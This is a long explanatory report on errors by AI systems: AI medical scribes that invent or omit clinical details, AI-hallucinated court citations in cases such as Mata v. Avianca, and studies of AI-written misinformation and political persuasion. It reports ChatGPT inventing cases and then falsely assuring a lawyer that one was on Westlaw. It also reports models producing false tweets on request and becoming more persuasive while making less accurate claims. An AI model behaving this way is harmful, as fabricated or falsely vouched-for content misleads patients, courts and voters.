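Scribes let doctors spend less time typing and more time with patients. An NHS evaluation covered more than 17,000 patient encounters in hospitals, GP practices, mental health services and ambulance teams. With scribes, clinicians spent 23.5% more time interacting directly with patients, appointments were 8.2% shorter, and clinicians saved two to three minutes per consultation. Hassey and Gooch (2026), in *The Silent Consultation, Where's Wally? & Nobody's Story*, accept these figures, although both doctors criticise scribes and Gooch has stopped using his.

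None of these figures measures accuracy. Lukac and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial of two products that included 48,349 visits with a scribe, but they collected reports of errors by survey and did not check the notes. The time saved also depends on how quickly doctors read the drafts, and a doctor who spent two minutes comparing each draft with the transcript would lose most or all of it.

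### From the recording to the signature

False content can enter at several points between the audio recording and the medical record. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same consultations through three commercial scribes, and *One note in three* provides many of the best-documented examples.

AI scribes work from a recording, so anything the microphone misses is lost to every later step. In one consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, but the note recorded a definite aspirin allergy. Such an entry could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

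Speech-recognition software then turns the recording into a transcript. It can mishear a word, which may be how a prescribed skin cream, Cetraben, became the antihistamine cetirizine in another note. It can also add whole sentences. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke and colleagues tested Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, and found that about 1% of transcripts contained phrases or sentences nobody had spoken. This happened more often when speakers paused a lot, as people with the language disorder aphasia often do. The tests date from 2023, so the rate is weak evidence about current products.

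Next, a language model summarises the transcript and arranges the summary under headings. In one consultation, a clinician proposed a thumb spica, a splint that holds the thumb still, then immediately chose a brace instead. The transcript included this correction, but the note read "Thumb spica applied", so the mistake arose in the summary. One of the three products received written transcripts instead of audio, and 21.3% of its notes still contained at least one error that passed the researchers' checks. The rates for the two products that received audio were about 40% and 42%. Transcription may explain part of that gap, but the products also differed in other ways.

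Finally, the clinician reads, corrects and signs the draft. Signing rarely adds anything false, but it turns a conjecture about what happened during the visit into the clinician's assertion that it happened.

### Twenty approved products in Ontario

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (May 2026) examined how the province chose its AI scribes. Supply Ontario, the provincial purchasing agency, gave every bidder the same two recordings of simulated consultations, and medical professionals assessed the notes. All 20 products that Supply Ontario later approved had made errors.

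Nine of the 20 products fabricated information. Some notes included referrals for therapy or blood tests that nobody had mentioned, and others stated "no masses found" although nobody said this in the recording. Twelve products recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one consultation, and six of those missed them in both, so 23 of the 40 notes lacked such details.

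These were procurement tests rather than patient visits, so the notes did not affect anyone's care. Two recordings are also too few to establish how often a product fails in ordinary practice. But the test was easier than a clinic in one respect, because vendors generated the notes out of the evaluators' sight. Vendors had to declare that they had not edited the notes, but the auditor points out that they could have processed a recording several times and submitted the best result.

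The errors had little influence on which products won approval. Accuracy accounted for 20 of the 530 available points, or about 4%, while a vendor's presence in Ontario accounted for 30%. Bidders needed 371 points overall but no minimum score for accuracy, so a product could score zero on accuracy and still qualify. The approved vendors averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy. Supply Ontario rejected the auditor's recommendation to give accuracy more weight, but agreed to set minimum scores in future.

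### A verified error in one note in three

Fox and colleagues used far more consultations than the Ontario evaluators, though again no real patients. Their 142 consultations comprised 57 recordings of UK clinicians with actors as patients, 45 simulated American consultations and 40 that the researchers wrote themselves. They counted errors in four steps:

1. The three products wrote 565 notes. One of them wrote two versions for each consultation.
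2. Claude Opus 5 searched every note twelve times, eleven times for a particular kind of error and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to keep.
3. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 separately reviewed each of the 5,898 against the note and the transcript, under instructions to reject it if they could reasonably defend what the note said.
4. Where the two disagreed, GPT-5.4 decided.

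This left 618 findings in 177 notes, or 31.3% of the total. Many findings are duplicates because several searches could find the same mistake. By one estimate, the 618 findings represent about 265 distinct errors. A doctor on the research team reviewed 21 of the findings and upheld 20. A clinician not otherwise involved in the study upheld all 12 findings in a separate sample.

Only some of the findings are fabrications. Additions made up 29.3%, wrong details 33.5% and omissions 23.1%, with the rest misplaced or hard to classify. By topic, the largest group concerned allergies and medication. One note listed the ibuprofen a patient took for period pain as nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. Another recorded a heart tracing as done when the patient still had to book it.

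Two of the products also included physical examinations in their notes of telephone calls. In one call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't, yet the note contained an examination section describing a rash. The patient may well have had the rash, but a later reader would believe a clinician had seen it. Fox and colleagues found such notes for ten consultations, but they can't give a rate because they don't know how many of the other consultations took place remotely.

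The study's design probably inflated some kinds of error. None of the products had access to a patient record, and when a name was inaudible or nobody had stated the patient's sex, they often made up the missing detail. One note called the patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. A scribe connected to a hospital's records would usually have the name already. Without the invented identities and calendar dates, the share of notes with a verified error falls to 24.8%.

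### How the review instruction changes the count

The reviewing models rejected about nine in ten of the possible errors. To find out how much this depended on the models' instructions, Fox and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 review about a fifth of the notes again, containing 1,295 possible errors. They kept the model, evidence and settings the same but changed the instructions. Instead of rejecting anything it could defend, the model now had to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable.

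| Reviewer and instruction | Possible errors upheld | Notes with at least one upheld error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with GPT-5.4 deciding disagreements | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Changing the instruction raised the number of upheld errors from 121 to 1,023. The lenient review upheld every error that the strict one did, so the two differed in their threshold for upholding an error rather than in which errors counted as worst.

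The difference is clearest for text under the wrong heading, where the strict process upheld 4.3% of complaints and the lenient review upheld 88.5%. A reviewer can nearly always defend an awkward placement because the information is in the note, but most doctors would still move it. A wrong dose is harder to defend. In the full study, the strict process upheld 32.2% of possible errors in doses and measurements, compared with 6.1% of possible omissions, because whether a note needed to mention something is a matter of judgement.

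Neither standard gives the true error rate. The two clinicians reviewed 13 possible errors that the models had rated important but rejected, and considered all 13 genuine, which suggests that the strict count is too low. But the lenient count of 96.5% includes notes whose only fault is a misplaced sentence. The strict figure of 31.3% is best read as the share of notes with an error that is hard to dispute.

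Studies can also seem to conflict because they count errors differently. In earlier audits, human reviewers classed between 54% and 86% of scribes' errors as omissions, compared with 23.1% here. Differences between products may explain some of that gap, but reviewers who were more willing to count a missing fact as an error would also explain some of it.

### Errors per sentence and errors per note

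In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) report a much lower figure for notes from their own system. According to Fox and colleagues' summary, 50 doctors checked 12,999 sentences and found hallucinations in 1.47% of them, or about 191.

A note has many sentences, and one bad sentence is enough to make it a note with an error. If each sentence has a 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, independently of the others, then for a note of n sentences:

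> chance of at least one hallucination = 1 − (1 − 0.0147)^n

If 1.47% of sentences contain a fabrication, and fabrications occur independently, the chance that a note contains at least one is 14% for 10 sentences, 31% for 25, and 52% for 50. The per-sentence rate is therefore compatible with about one note in three containing a fabrication.

Errors in real notes tend to cluster, which lowers the share of notes affected. A 25-sentence note would contain 0.37 hallucinated sentences on average, so if every affected note contained three, about 12% of notes would be affected.

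The close match at 25 sentences is a coincidence. Asgari and colleagues counted omissions separately, as 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts, whereas the 31.3% figure includes them. The studies also used different scribes and different standards of review.

Both research teams have a commercial interest in their results. Asgari and colleagues work for Tortus AI, a London company that makes a scribe and so benefits from a low rate per sentence. Asgari also works for an NHS trust. Fox and colleagues work for Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI and so benefits from a high rate per note. Fox and colleagues did not test or use Composo's products, and they published their prompts and findings so that others can repeat the count.

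Neither of those studies shows whether scribes make more mistakes than doctors who write their own notes. In research by another vendor, Palm and colleagues (2025) found hallucinations in 31% of a scribe's notes and 20% of doctors' notes on the same consultations. The high rate for doctors may mean that the reviewers defined hallucination broadly. Reddy and colleagues (2026) had 30 people rate notes on five standard cases without knowing who or what had written them. The notes from eleven scribes scored below those from 18 human note-takers on every aspect of quality.

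### How many errors clinicians catch

All these counts come from drafts, and the usual reassurance is that a clinician reads every draft before signing it. Fox and colleagues did not test how many of their 618 findings a signing doctor would notice. The closest evidence they cite is a study by Bergman and colleagues (2026), who all work for the vendor whose product they evaluated. Clinicians reading unaided found errors in 6.2% of the AI-written notes, while an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of them.

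The automated reviewer probably made some mistakes, but if it was always right, the clinicians missed the errors in about three quarters of the faulty notes. In related work, ten clinicians agreed only modestly on whether apparent errors in notes were genuine, so there may be no firm standard for checking either figure.

Doctors find some errors when asked to look. In a pilot by Taylor and colleagues (2026), doctors evaluated 356 of their own AI-drafted notes and reported accidental omissions in 18%. Doctors also readily confirm errors that are pointed out to them. The two clinicians who checked Fox and colleagues' results accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw, though they may have been inclined to agree with whatever they were shown. Catching errors during routine signing is harder, because the doctor has to find them unprompted, between patients and largely from memory.

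Invented details are especially easy to miss because they look like careful work. If a patient says the pain began yesterday and the note gives an exact date, the date doesn't look odd. Clinicians may also check notes less carefully when the software is usually reliable. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* lists overreliance on the software among the risks that hospitals and practices need to manage. Fox and colleagues suggest concentrating on the areas where serious errors were most common: allergies and medication, examinations, the patient's identity, the diagnosis, and plans that the note records as already carried out.

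Requiring clinicians to review AI output does not guarantee that errors stay out of medical records. Fortune (2025) reported that an AI tool called Annie had put invented diagnoses and a nonexistent "Health Hospital" into an NHS patient's record. A clinician should have reviewed the output before it was added, but the practice apparently failed to deal with the errors. Annie seems to have been summarising documents rather than a conversation, but the safeguard was the same.

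Doctors in Ontario received guidelines on checking the notes but did not have to confirm that they had checked them. The Auditor General of Ontario recommended that the software require this confirmation from every user. Supply Ontario accepted the recommendation but committed only to exploring with vendors whether future contracts could include such a feature.

Requiring doctors to confirm notes would make clear who was responsible for them and might stop a doctor from accidentally filing an unread draft. But it would not show that the doctor had read the draft carefully, since confirming takes one click. A hospital could learn more by comparing drafts with the signed versions. If an audit found serious errors in 30 of 100 drafts and doctors had corrected only five of those, signing would not be enough. To compare them, the hospital would have to keep the drafts, as California now requires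 police forces to do when they use AI to write reports. Software can also check drafts, though it detects additions more reliably than omissions.

### After an error enters the record

Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, describes a patient in England who read in a scribe's summary that she had demyelination, a form of nerve damage that occurs in multiple sclerosis. The test result was "null demyelination", meaning there was none, but the scribe had dropped the word "null".

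The patient was a health professional and noticed the mistake herself. Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) includes what appears to be her own account. She had to report the error to the service, and staff eventually corrected it, but she found it "very traumatising" to receive a false diagnosis and then be told it was a typo. A patient without medical training might have believed the diagnosis.

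Other patients told the watchdog about less obvious errors. One summary left out a consultant's instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medication. Another recorded a doctor advising a patient to keep taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. The 44 accounts Healthwatch England collected came from people who chose to respond, so they show what can go wrong but not how often. One respondent said a letter to their GP was more accurate than some previous ones.

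Patients are a weak last check because many don't know to look for errors. In a poll of 4,039 adults commissioned by Healthwatch England in April 2026, nearly 90% of the 2,795 who had had an appointment in the past year were not aware of any scribe being used. Many of their clinicians probably weren't using one, but others may not have mentioned it. People with speech or communication difficulties may face more errors and also find it harder to dispute them. One such patient read a note on the NHS app that matched neither their memory of the appointment nor what they had meant to say.

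An uncorrected error can also spread to other documents, because some products draft discharge summaries and letters from the existing record. A tool that accurately copies a false diagnosis from the record makes no faithfulness error, and checking the letter against the record will not reveal the mistake. The recording might reveal it, but only if someone has kept the recording and thinks to check it.

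### What the UK regulators require

The Ontario audit cited England as a good example because NHS England had told hospitals and practices to use only scribes registered as medical devices in Class I, the lowest-risk class. Eleven weeks later, the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) decided that most of these products were not medical devices.

Under the MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products*, published on 29 July 2026, whether an AI scribe counts as a medical device depends on what the manufacturer intends it to do. A scribe that only transcribes or summarises a conversation for a clinician to review has an administrative purpose, so the rules for medical devices do not apply. A product that suggests diagnoses is a medical device, as is one that saves its notes without review and orders tests by itself.

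An AI scribe designed to suggest diagnoses is a medical device, but one that invents a diagnosis by mistake may not be, because an unintended output does not by itself give a product a new purpose. The MHRA still recognises hallucination as a well-known hazard and expects manufacturers to reduce it through design before they rely on warnings.

The Royal College of Physicians expressed concern about the decision, and the BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports objections that it leaves doctors to judge the accuracy of products they are not trained to assess. The technology industry body techUK, in *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026), welcomed the clarity. Class I registration would not have guaranteed accurate notes, since only devices in higher classes need outside certification. But makers of medical devices must monitor their products after sale and report serious incidents to the MHRA,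 and those duties do not cover scribes that fall outside the definition of a medical device.

Hospitals and practices that buy scribes now bear much of the responsibility. NHS England tells them to make sure users review and approve every output before anyone acts on it, and to audit notes regularly. It keeps a register of suppliers, but the suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England checks only that their submissions are complete.

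Buyers should also ask each supplier for evidence of its rate of errors and omissions, but the guidance does not specify how to count them. A supplier could truthfully have reported errors in either 28% or 97% of the notes that Fox and colleagues reviewed twice.

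## Court filings that cite cases that do not exist

Courts around the world have dealt with more than 2,000 filings in which lawyers, or people representing themselves, relied on cases, quotations or other material that AI had invented. This happened even though anyone can look up a published court decision, whereas few people can check a medical note against the conversation it describes.

### Mata v. Avianca

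In the first prominent case, Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had injured his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca replied that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, the treaty that covers such claims. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit for suing. His firm's research service gave him only limited access to federal cases, so he tried ChatGPT, which he assumed was "like a super search engine".

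Judge P. Kevin Castel's opinion in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) quotes the prompts that the lawyer Steven Schwartz gave ChatGPT. Schwartz first told ChatGPT to argue that a bankruptcy pauses the time limit for suing, and it did so without citing any cases. When he then asked for case law, specific holdings and more cases, ChatGPT made them up.

At least six of the decisions cited in the resulting filing did not exist. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing under penalty of perjury. LoDuca had read it for style and grammar but had not looked up any of the cases.

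Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court they could not find most of the cases, and Castel could not find them either. He ordered LoDuca to produce copies. LoDuca and Schwartz filed excerpts, which ChatGPT had also generated, although Schwartz had already searched for one of the decisions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, without finding it. When he asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, it replied that the case was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main commercial legal databases.

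The ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K* reports that Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 and to write to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He found bad faith because the lawyers had avoided finding out the truth and had then misled the court, but he saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool for research. He wrote that the record "would look quite different" if the lawyers had admitted the mistake in March or April.

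### Easy to fake and easy to check

The full citation for the fake case was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines Co., Ltd.*, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019). It gives the parties, the volume and first page in the third series of the *Federal Reporter*, the court and the year. Language models are trained on many citations in this format and can fill in every part plausibly. The invented opinion also had a docket number and the names of three real judges, and it supported Schwartz's argument.

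The fabricated Varghese opinion contained errors that a careful reader could notice. It began with a claim over the death of George Scaria Varghese but later described a claim by Anish Varghese, whom an airline had turned away from an overbooked flight. One of the three judges it named sat on a different court. Judge Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish".

Looking up the citation would have revealed the problem sooner, because that citation in the *Federal Reporter* belongs to *J.D. v. Azar*, a case from another court. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free tool from the non-profit Free Law Project that looks up one citation at a time. Developers can use a related service to check every citation in a brief against a database of more than 18 million citations.

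Legal databases can also pick up fakes. Castel attached the *Varghese* opinion to his order as an example. According to the UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Westlaw and Lexis imported the opinion's full text and added links from it to other fake cases. Within days they replaced the text with an image. They now put warnings on decisions that discuss invented authorities.

Looking up a case can establish only that it exists. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson tested whether models could also find other errors. They put five kinds of error into excerpts from legal briefs and let GPT-5 search legal databases and the web.

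| Error | What a checker needs | Share GPT-5 found |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | A list of citations | 100% |
| The citation belongs to a different case | A list of citations | 97.1% |
| The quotation is not in the decision | The text of the decision | 82.6% |
| The decision does not support the point | The text, read carefully | 84.0% |
| The page number is wrong | The official page numbers | 18.2% |

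The last figure is low mainly because free databases often leave out the official page numbers. The percentages don't include false alarms, which would take up a court clerk's time.

Models also invent references to books and articles, as GPT-4 did when it gave Bown the wrong subtitle for a paper. These can be harder to check, because no single series of volumes contains all scholarship. Some end up in court. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a list of decisions that has a category for legal scholarship. The list includes a Texas filing with a false quotation from a work of legal scholarship, and a German case in which the court reduced an expert's fee to zero over fabricated material.

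### What Charlotin's database counts

Charlotin started the list in 2025 after noticing that there was little data on hallucinations in law. It had 116 cases that May (Willison, 2025), 1,455 on 17 May 2026 (Charlotin, *AI Hallucination Cases*) and 2,334 by late November (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

Charlotin normally includes a case only if a court decision found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, but some of the included decisions involve AI use that was alleged but not confirmed. Many entries record only a warning. A few may not involve AI. In one Missouri case, the court later accepted a technical audit suggesting that a person had made the errors.

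The database leaves out fakes that nobody noticed and those that a court noticed but did not write about. Coverage also depends on how easy court records are to find, so the United States is better represented than most countries. Nobody knows how many filings people write with AI, so an error rate cannot be calculated from the total. Charlotin told Robert that there aren't that many cases, "all things considered".

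The number of new cases has started to fall. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. These figures probably exaggerate the decline, because decisions take time to reach the database. The November total includes 2,217 cases from before October, but the database had only 2,184 entries in total on 10 October, so Charlotin must have added at least 33 older decisions after that.

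Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better models and tools. Another possible reason is that the remaining errors are harder to spot. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a federal appeals court's observation in February that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or misstatements of law. A judge who finds a real case at the cited page may not check whether the filing quotes or describes it accurately.

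### Who files them

In October 2026, Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American cases in the database. People representing themselves accounted for 885 and lawyers for 587. Cases involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in about the first nine months of 2026.

Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, examined 114 American cases involving lawyers, decided between June 2023 and October 2025. Of the 129 firms and government offices involved, half were solo practices and 39.5% were firms with 2 to 25 lawyers. Plaintiffs' lawyers were responsible in 56% of the cases and defendants' lawyers in 31%.

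Small firms have less support and often less access to expensive databases, so they may well make this mistake more often. But Pfefferkorn did not compare these shares with the shares of all court filings that come from small firms and from plaintiffs. Large firms may also catch more fakes before filing, though her sample included two firms with more than 1,000 lawyers, K&L Gates and Morgan & Morgan.

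Government lawyers have also cited cases that do not exist. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026) quotes a Guardian report that a senior British prosecutor cited an imaginary precedent, apparently from an AI response to an internet search. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) had counted 100 confirmed or suspected cases in Britain by late October.

### Legal research tools that search real cases

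Several companies sell legal research tools that retrieve real court decisions and give them to the model before it answers. Some vendors advertised these tools as free of hallucinations. Varun Magesh and colleagues reported in a 2025 article, cited by the UNC Law Library, that such tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. They tested Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, alongside GPT-4, a model from 2023. The results are therefore weak evidence about the tools on sale in late 2026.

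Retrieval can fail because the software fetches the wrong decisions or because the model misdescribes the right ones. The second error may be hard for a lawyer to spot, because the link in the answer leads to a real case. According to beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026), Charlotin found that most vendors had overstated their claims about hallucination and later backtracked, at least implicitly.

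Lawyers have also got into trouble with these products. In April 2026 a lawyer in *United States v. Farris* admitted using CoCounsel, a Westlaw product, and the appeals court warned that tools from trusted legal companies still carry a risk. The database probably understates how often this happens, because in most cases involving American lawyers nobody identified the tool. An early entry for *Cojom v. Roblen*, a Connecticut case, also listed the tool as unidentified, although the judge had identified it as Descrybe.AI, a legal research product.

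In a later test of general chatbots, Liu and colleagues gave about 100 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT's free models and checked more than 8,000 citations. The GPT-4o models did much better than GPT-3.5, but GPT-5.1 did worse than the GPT-4o models, with a hallucination rate of 6.57%. At that rate, a brief with ten citations has about a 49% chance of containing at least one hallucinated citation, if the errors are independent.

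This seems to conflict with Charlotin's view that better models explain the recent decline. But GPT-5.1 is several versions behind the models of late 2026, and most law firms use a paid version, not the free one. The strongest models still make other kinds of legal mistakes. Hicks reports that in tests by the legal AI company Harvey, these models sometimes conceded points the client could have contested, or relied on decisions that other courts had set aside.

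### LNU v. Blanche

In *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), the Ninth Circuit sanctioned two immigration lawyers, Mike Singh Sethi and William Rounds, who represented three people whose asylum claims had failed. Sethi's opening brief cited two cases that do not exist and contained fabricated quotations.

The lawyers filed a motion to correct the brief and blamed typing errors. They repeatedly denied that AI was responsible, even after the judges ordered them to explain themselves. They eventually admitted it was "probable" that the people who wrote their briefs had used AI without permission. They also admitted not checking the citations before filing. The judges wrote that at every step the lawyers had "knowingly or recklessly made false statements to this court", as quoted in the ABA Journal's *Attorneys' lack of candor over AI errors leads to stricter sanctions*.

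The court ordered each lawyer to pay $2,500 and suspended both from practising before it for six months. It also required certifications from their firm for two years. The judges wrote that "lesser sanctions may have been warranted" if the lawyers had disclosed the use of AI and apologised in the motion to correct.

In November 2025 the Ninth Circuit granted the clients' petition despite the fake cases. The petition mainly concerned whether the immigration judge had been right to disbelieve the clients. The fake cases were therefore unnecessary, and the lawyers were punished mostly for what they did afterwards.

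### Fines, suspensions and certificates

*LNU* is one of several cases in which denial made things worse. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (2026), Elrod fined a Dallas lawyer $2,500 over a brief with 21 errors. The lawyer first denied using AI, then said she had used it only to tidy her prose. Elrod wrote that the court would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming.

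Other judges have gone further. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a dispute over a lawyer's fees, both sides cited invented cases, and according to Steptoe the judge removed all four lawyers. But most penalties are modest. Vaquill AI found a dollar figure in only 158 of the 587 cases involving American lawyers. These amounts, which include orders to pay the other side's costs, had a median of $3,000 and a maximum of about $110,000.

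Some courts have also changed their rules. In May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court began requiring filings to include a verification that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. A Connecticut committee has proposed a rule under which a party could lose the whole case over such errors (Sawicki, 2026, *Conn. Court Rule Would Make Lawyers Verify All AI Citations*). The Fifth Circuit, where Elrod sits, considered a special rule for AI but decided in 2024 that its existing rules were enough.

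The Fifth Circuit has a point, because a federal rule that long predates ChatGPT already makes anyone who signs a filing certify that they have made reasonable inquiries and that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports their position. LoDuca signed under penalty of perjury without looking anything up. A new certificate removes the excuse of not knowing, but like a doctor's confirmation of a scribe's note, it doesn't show that anyone checked. If lawyers had to attach or link to each decision they cite, they would find it harder to file without looking the cases up.

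### Why people still don't check

In *Mata*, Schwartz said he had not known ChatGPT could invent cases. Few lawyers can say that now, but knowing about the problem does not always prevent it. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a Delaware lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. When he learned that quotations in his brief were fake, he removed the quotation marks but left the false account of the cases in place, and he had to pay $2,500.

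In *Cojom v. Roblen, LLC* (2025), a District of Connecticut case, a lawyer cited cases that did not exist even though he could easily have checked them. David Stich, who represented a restaurant worker claiming unpaid wages, described himself as very good at research on Lexis. He used Descrybe.AI for a brief, recognised some of the cases it supplied and assumed the rest were real too. He said the genuine citations gave him "a false sense of confidence".

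The restaurant's owner had failed to respond to the lawsuit, and the court had awarded the worker more than $214,000, according to Law360. The owner then asked the court to set the judgment aside. Because he had no lawyer, nobody on his side was likely to notice that three of the decisions cited against him did not exist. Judge Janet Hall discovered the false citations while preparing her ruling. Stich admitted the mistake at once, cancelled his subscription and took a course on AI. Hall fined him $500.

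Hall's check worked, but judges don't always check citations. *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says* (Belanger, 2025) reports that a Georgia judge ruled for a party who had apparently relied on fake citations, and that an appeals court later vacated the order. In such cases, the losing party may never have used AI.

The low penalties may also discourage checking. Suppose looking up every case in a brief takes $300 of a lawyer's time, and one unchecked brief in 20 contains a fake. The lawyer would spend $6,000 to avoid one fake. That is twice the median penalty, so checking would cost more than it saved in fines even if courts caught and fined every offender. The risk of suspension or public embarrassment makes checking more worthwhile, and software that checks a whole brief at once makes it far cheaper.

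Many people without lawyers do not know that chatbots invent cases, and Liu and colleagues found that the written instructions courts give them don't mention the problem. Those who do know may be able to confirm that a case exists but not read it, because the full text of many American decisions is behind a paywall. In Canada, a free non-profit database covers most court opinions, so judges can reasonably expect everyone to check their citations.

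Liu and colleagues suggest that courts could screen citations automatically when documents arrive. A screen for only nonexistent cases would miss the false quotations and misdescribed rulings that now seem to be more common, but it could have flagged the three fake cases cited in *Cojom* before the restaurant owner had to respond to them.

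## Deliberate use: persuasive falsehoods and text posing as human

Some people deliberately use language models to write false text, such as a false story about vaccines or comments in the voice of a person who doesn't exist. By contrast, a lawyer who files an invented case usually believes it is real. Researchers have mostly studied deliberate misuse by measuring how often readers believe such text and how much it changes their opinions.

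### False posts about health and science

An early experiment found that OpenAI's GPT-3 could both inform and mislead people better than human writers. In *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023) had the model write true and false tweets on eleven subjects, including vaccines, climate change and evolution. They also collected true and false tweets by Twitter users, then asked 697 people to judge tweets from a pool of 220.

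People correctly recognised 84% of GPT-3's true tweets as true, but only 72% of the users'. They also judged GPT-3's faster, in an average of 21 seconds rather than 29, and the researchers suggest its wording was easier to understand. People mistook more of GPT-3's false tweets for true as well, but the gap was smaller, at 11% compared with 8% of the users'. When people guessed whether a person or GPT-3 had written a tweet, they were right only about half the time.

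When asked for a false tweet, GPT-3 produced one in 80 of 102 attempts. The researchers used only tweets that matched the request, so the results don't measure how GPT-3 would have done without a person checking its output. The respondents also knew they were looking for falsehoods, unlike someone scrolling through a feed.

### Changing political opinions

Later experiments tested conversations as well as single messages. The largest, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had 19 models talk to 76,977 UK adults about 707 political issues. *Science* published the study later that year. The models ranged from small open ones to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. Each argued for an assigned position, and participants rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

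A March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions moved them by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. Conversations with a model were 41–52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. A month later, 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

Tailoring the argument to the individual added only about 0.4 points on average. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence added much more, raising the average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear gain from either tailoring or interaction, but their studies were smaller.

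Fact-checking software rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. But two of the three changes to training in this table made models both more persuasive and less accurate:

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on the share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Newer training of GPT-4o (March 2025 against August 2024) | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| Open models optimised for persuasion | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
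| Open models trained on earlier persuasive conversations | +0.3 points (not significant) | +4.9 points |

Asking for facts also lowered accuracy. With that instruction, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and the share rated accurate fell from 78% to 62%. That is nine or ten inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about two. A model asked for more evidence may run out of well-known facts and turn to rarer ones, where the statistical theory of hallucination predicts more errors. The researchers did not test this explanation.

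People's views of candidates seem harder to change than their views on policies. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes experiments by Lin and colleagues around national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. More than 2,300 Americans talked to a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The conversations raised support for that candidate by about 2–3 points out of 100, and a third of the effect remained a month later. On a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the effect exceeded ten points. The models made some false claims, especially when supporting right-leaning candidates, even though the researchers had told them to stick to the facts.

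### Whether false claims persuade people better

On ordinary political issues, the evidence suggests that any extra false claims in the most persuasive conversations are a by-product of making so many claims, rather than what persuades people.

In their 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, and it became no more persuasive. This is weak evidence, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The researchers also made a more informative comparison across all the experimental conditions, and found that those with a larger number of inaccurate claims were no more persuasive after adjusting for the total number of claims.

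A second set of experiments tested the effect of volume more directly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) first compared models with several groups of people. Random members of the public moved opinions by 4.7 points and professional canvassers by 6.9. Elite debaters, who had chosen the issues, spent about eight hours preparing and competed for cash prizes, moved them by 8.3. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, averaged about 13.

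The models wrote replies averaging 294 words almost instantly, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the models to the debaters' length and speed, the number of checkable claims the models made fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. The models then did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally strongly associated with persuasion. Participants also seemed unable to tell them apart, because the share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether participants felt the partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Someone arguing about immigration therefore seems to gain or lose little by lying.

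### Arguing for conspiracy theories

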